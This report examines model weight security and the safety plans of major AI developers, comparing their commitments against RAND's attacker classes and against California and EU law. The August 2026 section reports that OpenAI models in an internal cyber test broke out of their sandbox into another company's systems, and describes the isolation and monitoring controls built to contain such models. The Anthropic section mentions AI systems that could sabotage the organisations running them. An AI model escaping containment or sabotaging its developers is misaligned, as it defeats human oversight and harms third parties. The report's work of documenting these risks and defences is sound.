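# Model weight security and the safety commitments that depend on it

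## What model weights are and why safety plans rely on keeping them secret

Model weight security is the protection of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, against theft, unauthorised copying and leaks. Developers always had a commercial reason to care about it, since a rival who obtained the weights would have the product. It also became a public safety question from September 2023, when companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to publish documents on how they would handle severe risks from their models, including help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. This report calls these documents safety plans, though developers use names such as scaling policy, preparedness framework and safety framework. In them, developers promise to restrict what users can do with a model, to give some models to selected users first,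 and under certain conditions to delay a release or stop development. Most of these measures work through the developer's own computers and decisions, so they do not constrain someone who has a copy of the weights and can run the model elsewhere.

### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between two units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, the developer feeds the network examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Repeating this across billions or trillions of examples sets the values of the weights, so no engineer chooses them individually.

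This long first stage, called pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. It shifts the weights enough to change how the model behaves, for example by making it better at reading X-rays or making it decline dangerous requests. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs a question through the weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights.

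Training a leading model costs far more than running one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. These figures date from 2024, and the gap has since narrowed in one respect, because newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they answer and so need more computing power for each question. Running a stolen reasoning model for a large number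 of users would take a lot of hardware, though running it for a small team would take far less.

Copying model weights costs almost nothing. RAND put the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) in the terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. This size helps defenders somewhat, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a transfer of a short document. To run the copy, its holder still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from them.

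*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares model weights with the methods and design know-how behind a model. A stolen training method is directly useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but they can apply it to one generation of models after another. Someone who steals a weight file can run and fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research. The weights are the more urgent secret for a safety plan, because such plans mostly concern who can use a particular model's dangerous abilities.

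A developer whose model weights are stolen has no way to get the copy back. The developer may not even learn of the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration examined the loss of control over weights in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are out, users can fine-tune the model, including to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw access or see what users do, because users run the model on their own or rented machines. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

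All of this applies equally to anyone holding a stolen copy, but the number of holders can differ. An intelligence service may keep a stolen file to itself for years, whereas a leak lets anyone download it. The NTIA also noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which could limit the damage by making legal takedown requests more effective. Such requests would be of some use against a leaked model with many small users, but of hardly any use against a state with its own data centres.

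### What a safety plan contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such plans in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares their plans. Several developers have since replaced the versions it covers, but plans still usually contain the parts it describes.

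Most plans depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger protections in place. An example is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. Nine of the twelve plans had thresholds of this kind. Developers test their models, usually before release and at intervals during training, to see whether any of them is approaching a threshold.

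All twelve plans contained usage safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content), monitors how customers use the service, and closes the accounts of those who abuse it. Developers often also stage access, giving a model to a few vetted users before releasing it to everyone, or never releasing it more widely. According to the NTIA, releasing in stages gives researchers time to study the model and can reveal risks at one stage before the developer moves on to the next.

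Pause commitments are promises to withhold a release or halt development until the protections are ready. Nine plans set conditions for withholding a release, and eight for halting development. A developer may well make one promise without the other.

Eleven plans included security for the weights that gets stronger as the models become more capable. The exception was the plan from Naver, a South Korean internet company, which still included usage safeguards and conditions for withholding a release. The remaining parts of the plans are procedural and cover how to test a model without understating its abilities, who oversees compliance, and when to revise the plan.

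### The dependency claim

Safety plans list weight security as one measure among several, but the dependency claim is that the others work only as long as the weights stay secure.

People ordinarily use a closed model without access to its weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's service, which runs the model on the developer's computers and returns the answers. Usage safeguards operate within that service, where classifiers scan traffic, monitoring relies on the service's records, and bans close accounts. Staged access determines who gets an account. A pause covers only the developer's own training runs, internal use and release date. A capability threshold obliges only the developer to act, and only on the model in its possession. All of these measures therefore depend on users having to go through the developer. Once a copy of the model exists outside the developer's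 control, its holder can use it without encountering any of them.

No developer keeps just one copy of a model's weights, but the copies don't threaten the safety plan as long as they remain under the developer's control and subject to its rules. RAND distinguished five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, remarked that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

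Developers train refusals into the weights, so refusals, unlike classifiers and bans, remain in a stolen copy. The stolen model at first declines the same requests as before, but the thief can fine-tune it to stop refusing, so refusals only delay misuse.

The argument is hard to fault when applied to the person who holds the copy, but a safety plan also has to deal with everyone else. After a theft, the developer's classifiers still screen requests from its ordinary users, and most people who would like to misuse the model won't have the stolen file unless the thief shares it. How much a theft matters also depends on what the stolen model can do that freely available ones cannot. The NTIA based its analysis of open-weight models on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what closed models, other technologies and already published weights make possible. The same test applies to theft.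 The developer's safety plan loses little if the stolen model is no better at dangerous tasks than one anybody can download, but a thief who takes a model well ahead of the published ones has taken most of what the plan was meant to protect.

For these reasons "everything depends on weight security" is too blunt, and the claim is easier to judge measure by measure. It can hold at three strengths:

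- **Theft cancels the measure.** The measure has no effect on a person who holds a copy. An account ban is a plain case, because the thief has no account to lose.
- **Theft weakens the measure.** Part of its effect survives, or the effect lasts for a shorter time. A developer that withholds a release still keeps the model from the general public, though no longer from the thief.
- **Theft leaves the measure untouched.** The measure never depended on exclusive possession. The results of a developer's tests for dangerous abilities, for instance, are as informative after a theft as they were before it.

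How much a safety measure still helps after weights are stolen can depend on who ends up with them. Withholding a model from release keeps much of its value if one government has the weights and guards them, but loses nearly all of it if the weights leak to the public.

### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND devised one scale for attempts to steal model weights and another for the defenses against them. Operational capacity (OC) sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time, money and access behind them. Security levels (SL) are five grades of protection, each defined by the class of attack it should stop. Because OC classes describe operations, one group's attacks can fall into different classes. A capable gang of hackers counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target in mind, but may count as OC3 in a sustained campaign against one company. The term "state-level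 attacker" covers OC4 and OC5.

| Attacker class | Means behind one operation | Example | Matching security level | A measure that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication |
| OC2, professional but opportunistic | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | SL2: likely stops most such attempts | Weights stored only on servers, never on local devices |
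| OC3, criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and more access | Well-known criminal hacker group; disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber institution | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored group | SL4: likely stops most such operations | Limits on output rate built into hardware |
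| OC5, top-priority operation by a top institution | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly stop most such operations | Outside production use, weights kept on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND worded the higher levels more cautiously, and at the top it required only a plausible claim to stop most OC5 operations. It also judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024.

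To match security measures to attackers, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at weights, and the experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. The score represented the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND then assigned the defences against each method to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. For example, eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them are needed only at the upper levels. RAND revised the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers in case one fails. SL3 requires two independent layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

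The scores refer to single operations, so a defence that would stop nearly every attempt may still fail over time. RAND estimated that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. As an illustration, if 100 of those operations targeted one developer and each independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

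A security level is a goal, and the list of measures attached to it is RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to meet that goal. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on those for the upper two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore called its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offered them to security teams as information. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first version of a formal standard for the top level. No examiner awards levels under RAND's scheme, and no developer has publicly shown that it has reached one. A developer that names SL3 or SL4 in its safety plan is stating which attackers it means to stop.

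## What security the developers' plans require as models grow more capable

After deciding which attackers to stop, a developer still has to decide when the protection must be ready and what happens if it is late. Safety plans differ on both points, on the capability threshold that triggers their security requirements, and on whether those requirements are promises or goals.

A model needs weight security earlier than it needs usage safeguards. A developer can reasonably finish a classifier just before release, because it serves no purpose until the model has users. But weights exist from the start of training, and a thief can take them before any customer has used the model. If a developer requires strong security only at release, the model goes without it during training, testing and internal use, when its abilities are likely to be furthest ahead of anything the public can download.

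### Anthropic's original condition

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and made security a condition of developing more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the document, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. Because the commitment covered training, the security measures had to be in place before such a model was finished.

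The protections came in sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. From October 2024, each set consisted of a security standard and a deployment standard, which covered usage safeguards. When a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to move up to the ASL-3 version of one or both standards. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales, despite their similar names.

A condition on training works only if the developer can tell when a model is approaching a threshold. Anthropic's first policy therefore required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale between the model it tested and one that would cross the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments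 from three months to six. Both changes made the policy easier to follow but gave the company more discretion over when the stronger security had to be in place.

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the specific safeguards required for ASL-3 security with an overall standard and requirements for meeting it. This made compliance harder for outsiders to verify, because they can check a list item by item but need inside knowledge of the company's systems to judge an overall standard. Anthropic also dropped protection against distillation (training another model on a model's answers) from the lower ASL-2 standard, on the grounds that models at that level did not yet have dangerous abilities.

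Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, which is still on the page where it logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have standing access to the weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device, and would then receive temporary access with the fewest possible permissions. Researchers would use tools that worked without direct access to the weights, similar to the measure RAND's scheme introduces at SL3. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to plant decoys, including fake weight files, to expose any intruder who touched them.

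In March 2025 Anthropic named thresholds that would require stronger security than ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Two months later, version 2.2 of its policy made ASL-3 easier to meet by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to a model in May 2025, the same month it made this change.

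### Anthropic's company and industry columns

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the unconditional promise. In version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all leading developers do. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

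The argument has some force for weight security. If three companies have equally capable models and only one guards its weights well, a thief can go to the other two. The argument is much weaker for the company with the best model, because a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes its lead is significant.

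Outside that case, the policy now separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists both for each of four capability thresholds.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. In the company column, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, continual testing for ways round the safeguards, and "a number of noteworthy security controls", which the table does not specify. In the industry column, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become much more dangerous, whether they use the service or steal the weights. This would probably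 require only modest precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it.

**Novel chemical and biological weapons.** A model at this threshold can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whose scarcity now keeps well-funded teams from designing new weapons. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The security level in the industry column rises to "roughly in line with RAND SL4", so that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or altered weights. In the company column, Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It adds a wider range of covered uses and policy recommendations on how to detect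 and respond to the most worrying threats, but neither makes the weights harder to steal.

**Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.** This row covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. The recommended measures are internal compartments, code review and monitoring, and neither column mentions theft. Keeping outsiders away from the weights would not remove the danger, because it arises inside the organisation that runs the system.

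Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold combined increase. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in the same time. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, however much work they do.

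For models that could replace an entire AI research staff, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 across the industry. But it also says developers should be able to make a far more demanding argument, that stealing the weights would not make any user or team, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. RAND reserves SL5 for defense against a state's top-priority operations, and such a model might well become the target of one. Anthropic leaves room to adjust the level by saying that security should match the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers or states inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by each other.

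In the company column, Anthropic responds to automated research by promising to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. The logs would help to detect a theft. The research projects may eventually produce better defences, but Anthropic could complete them and still lack the security it was looking for.

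The promises in the two columns also differ in strength. Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry column. In the company column, it promises to keep protections at ASL-3 or better, though the details may change. The security projects belong to a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says the goals in the roadmap are not hard commitments, but it will publicly grade itself on them. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched the projects and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

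Anthropic's firmest commitment is now to disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that describes the security in place for the models it covers, lists the thresholds Anthropic believes it has crossed, and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If its practices later depart from the description, it must track and report noteworthy changes. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the protections are adequate. If their case rests largely on the risk that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Readers may learn more about Anthropic's security from these reports than they would have under the 2023 policy, but weak security alone no longer stops a training run.

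### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, OpenAI promised to tailor security to any model with a high or critical risk score before mitigation, to prevent exfiltration. That score measures what the model can do without refusals, classifiers and other safeguards. OpenAI used the score after mitigation to decide on release and further development. The score before mitigation suits a rule about theft because a stolen copy soon loses its safeguards.

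The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

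AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, reads High as a trigger for security controls in all three areas. It limits usage safeguards to "external deployment" but does not limit security controls in this way, which suggests that a High model needs them even when it is used only inside the company. For AI self-improvement, security controls are the only response it lists at High. A model reaches that threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer. Such a model is dangerous mainly in the hands of a rival laboratory or a state that wants to speed up its own research, so it makes sense to concentrate on protecting the weights. The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities, an omission that became important in August 2026.

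OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is more specific about how to protect weights than about when. The company lists encryption of weights in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, multifactor authentication and approval by more than one person. It also limits how fast staff can transfer data through the software that gives access to the weights, screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts outgoing connections from the isolated environments in which models run. Outside assessors test the controls.

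These measures apply to unreleased weights in general. The document sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, but OpenAI does not assign stronger security to higher tiers. The document names insiders as a threat but doesn't say which outside attackers, such as criminal gangs or intelligence services, the controls should stop.

### The August 2026 halt on GPT-6 Astra

The Critical threshold first affected OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models in an internal cyber test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a different model that was then unreleased, was not involved. But in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold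 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

OpenAI imposed stricter security controls on its more capable models and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the company's own framework. The pause went further than a delayed release would have, because it applied to training and testing inside the company.

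The listed controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, additional monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". That last item is the announcement's only direct reference to the weights. OpenAI did not disclose what the enhanced protections were, which thieves they were meant to stop, or whether weight protection was the reason any paused activity had failed the requirement.

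OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a longer account published on 18 August, describes controls meant mainly to contain the model. OpenAI required stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code. It cut riskier work off from the internet so that one compromised component would not by itself open a route out, and it removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Monitoring programs examined the model's internal activity and escalated suspicious behaviour to more thorough automated investigators. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, the company expected them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

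That account does not cover weights, but some of the controls would also make them harder to steal. An intruder would find it harder to enter a cluster that is cut off from the internet, or to send terabytes out of it. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an attacker gains by taking over an employee's account. Judging by what the company published, the halt was mainly about what Astra might do to other people's systems, and protection against theft was one item among several.

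OpenAI was also holding back other work, for partly different reasons. It had stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. It also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. For Astra specifically, it required the strictest level of security for all work with the model, and it applied the same level to other cyber-related work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra activities still did not meet that requirement and remained paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that the largest run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*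 (2026) that the model met the threshold.

The halt shows that a developer can make security a condition of continuing, and can withstand the consequences, even with rivals close behind. OpenAI also acted on a suspicion, 25 days before it confirmed the result. But it reached its conclusion by testing a model that already existed, and it introduced the stricter controls afterwards. Anyone who copied the weights in July would have obtained a possibly Critical model while OpenAI was still protecting it as a less dangerous one. Any security requirement that depends on a test result has this weakness, unless the developer raises security in advance for the model it expects to build.

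OpenAI has since said more about when protections must be in place. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model to behave well.

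In this account, OpenAI uses "security" for the layer that limits which files, tools and networks the model can touch. In the 2023 framework, security meant preventing exfiltration of the model. A developer can get much better at containing its model without much reducing the risk that an outsider copies the weights.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds: roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons of mass casualties or with large cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team at Google. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind sees theft as most serious when the stolen model can do research, because the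 thief could use it to build better models. These are recommendations, and the company cautioned that strict security at one developer is worth much less if others do not adopt it.

The plans that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 do not mention RAND security levels. Meta would withhold a model that reached its high-risk threshold, limit access to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and exfiltration. At the critical threshold, it would stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts and secure the model as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Good security is expensive, so a company can always argue that the next measure is commercially impracticable.

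Microsoft described the attackers more clearly. For high-risk models it promised security against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's description of SL3. For critical-risk models it promised its strongest protections but acknowledged that security practices were not yet mature enough to protect them effectively. Amazon promised to add security measures against unauthorised access to weights once a model crossed a critical capability threshold, and not to deploy the model without suitable safeguards. Such a promise takes effect at release and does not specify how well Amazon must protect the model before then.

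xAI set a standard for the company as a whole. Its August 2025 plan described its security as sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Since the standard does not depend on a threshold, it should already be in force when a more dangerous model appears. For the same reason, nothing in it obliges xAI to aim higher for that model.

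### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a site that covers AI news, the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it secures its weights. The statute covers unauthorised transfer or modification of unreleased weights by insiders as well as outsiders.

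SB 53 requires large developers to describe their practices and follow that description, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but it does not set a security level. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty once a developer includes it in the required framework, which gives companies a reason to keep that framework general. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline legal requirements and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents. As a result, the most ambitious security language tends to appear in documents that were not written to comply with the law.

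The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to be able to do soon.

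The code also lists protections, including encryption of weights, strict control over access, and independent testing. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives, and may phase in its protections as its models become more capable. The code requires protection from training until the developer deletes or publishes the weights. It exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI lists its weight protections under headings that closely match the code's.

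Neither the Act nor the code requires SL3, SL4 or any other fixed level, and each signatory chooses which state-level attackers, if any, to include in its security goal. The code is clearer about timing than most company plans, because its security duty applies before release.

### The requirements compared

The table gives the voluntary plans by their own terms. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI it describes the 2025 versions.

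| Plan or law | Trigger | Security and attacker | When it must exist | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, company column | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 or stronger; excludes sophisticated insiders under the 2025 definition | Continuously; no gate before training | Promise, with details open to change |
| Anthropic, company column | Automated research | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers; logs of critical development work | No stage set | Projects are goals |
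| Anthropic, industry column | Novel weapons or automated research | Roughly SL4, matched to the strongest plausible attacker | No stage set | Recommendation; partly binding on Anthropic if it has a clear lead in automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High | Security controls in all three risk areas | Before release, and apparently during internal use | Company's own rule |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk; for Astra, isolation, monitoring and undisclosed weight protections | During development | Company's own rule; it paused work in August 2026 |
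| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None for security | Encryption, access controls and monitoring; names insiders but no class of outsider | While weights are unreleased | Published to meet legal duties |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons or cyberattack help; accelerated research; automated research | Roughly SL2; SL3; SL4 | Tied to the threshold | Recommendation |
| Meta | High or critical risk | Protection against hacking and exfiltration; few people with access | During development | Promise, limited at critical risk by feasibility and cost |
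| Microsoft | High risk | Stops most cybercrime groups and insiders | Tied to the threshold | Promise |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | Prevents unauthorised access to weights | Before release | Promise |
| xAI | None | Stops motivated attackers without state backing | Already in place, according to xAI | Company's own description |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model with systemic risk, unless a more capable one is freely available | Adequate protection; at least non-state outsiders and insiders | Whole life of the model | Act binding; code voluntary |
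| California's SB 53 | Large developer of a frontier model | Whatever the developer describes, against insiders and outsiders | While weights are unreleased | Duty to publish and comply |

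## How weights could be taken, and what slows a thief

Whether any of these requirements would stop a thief depends on how many routes lead to the weights and how hard it is to move a very large file unnoticed. The developer has to guard every route, because a thief needs only one. But a thief who reaches the weights still has to get terabytes of data out, which takes time.

### RAND's list of routes

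RAND sorted its 38 routes into nine categories. Most are familiar from ordinary computer crime and espionage, and RAND found evidence that attackers had used the great majority of them against real targets. It also included a few that had no public evidence but that several experts vouched for, and some AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely.

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
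|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to make the developer's computers follow the attacker's instructions |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains the password or key of someone who has access |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a spare copy of the weights, or a less protected way in |
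| AI-specific methods | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or imitates a model by collecting its answers |
| Access to closed data or networks | 3 | Reaches networks cut off from the internet, taps lines, or picks up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters buildings or handles hardware; at the extreme, takes over the site by military force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Comes in through a supplier's products, code or knowledge |
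| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants an employee, or uses influence over the organisation |

Strong protection in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer can have excellent access controls and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less protected machine. RAND pointed out that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft had all suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security.

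RAND's security levels (SLs), which match defences to attackers, give a rough idea of who can use which route. Amateurs can exploit out-of-date software because ready-made toolkits search for known flaws automatically, so RAND includes regular updates in SL1. Abuse of access by staff becomes a concern at attacker category OC3, and programmes to detect it start at SL3. Picking up stray signals from electronic equipment is mostly a method used by states. Protection against the simplest versions starts at SL4, and protection against advanced ones at SL5.

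In its summary, RAND judged that about a dozen routes were probably out of reach for attackers without state backing but feasible for states. Its detailed scoring puts the eight routes mentioned earlier in that group. The experts differed most over stray signals and over attackers with a large stock of software flaws that nobody else has found. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific methods was very uncertain.

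### Employees

RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a serious danger. An employee who works on a model already has a reason to be near its weights and can skip many of the obstacles an outsider faces. Outsiders can gain the same advantages by taking over an employee's account or computer. The intruders who breached the password manager LastPass exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

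The simplest defence is to give fewer people access, but RAND's experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. To get around the disagreement, RAND introduces copy-resistant software at SL3, so that fewer people need full access. The measures become more intrusive at higher levels, and include occasional integrity tests for employees at SL4 and supervised access for everyone at SL5. The experts argued most about measures of this kind, which reduce productivity and make it harder for colleagues to work together.

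Anthropic's 2025 definition of ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, so outsiders can't assume from it that the company would stop a well-placed employee. In the spring of 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that the letters contained nine questions and asked for replies by 20 May. The senators asked how the companies vet and monitor staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of those have direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and how the number has changed.

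The total number of people with privileged access would be a more useful figure than a breakdown by nationality. Bribery and extortion work on citizens of any country, and an intruder using a stolen account would appear to have the account holder's nationality.

### Suppliers and cloud hosts

A developer depends on other companies for chips, software libraries, network equipment and often the data centre itself. An attacker who can't break into the developer directly may compromise one of these suppliers and get in through its products. RAND recommended that from SL3 up a developer monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL5 it should build software and hardware itself or buy them only from extremely reliable sources. No developer can easily meet that standard, because the AI industry relies heavily on shared open-source code and a few chipmakers.

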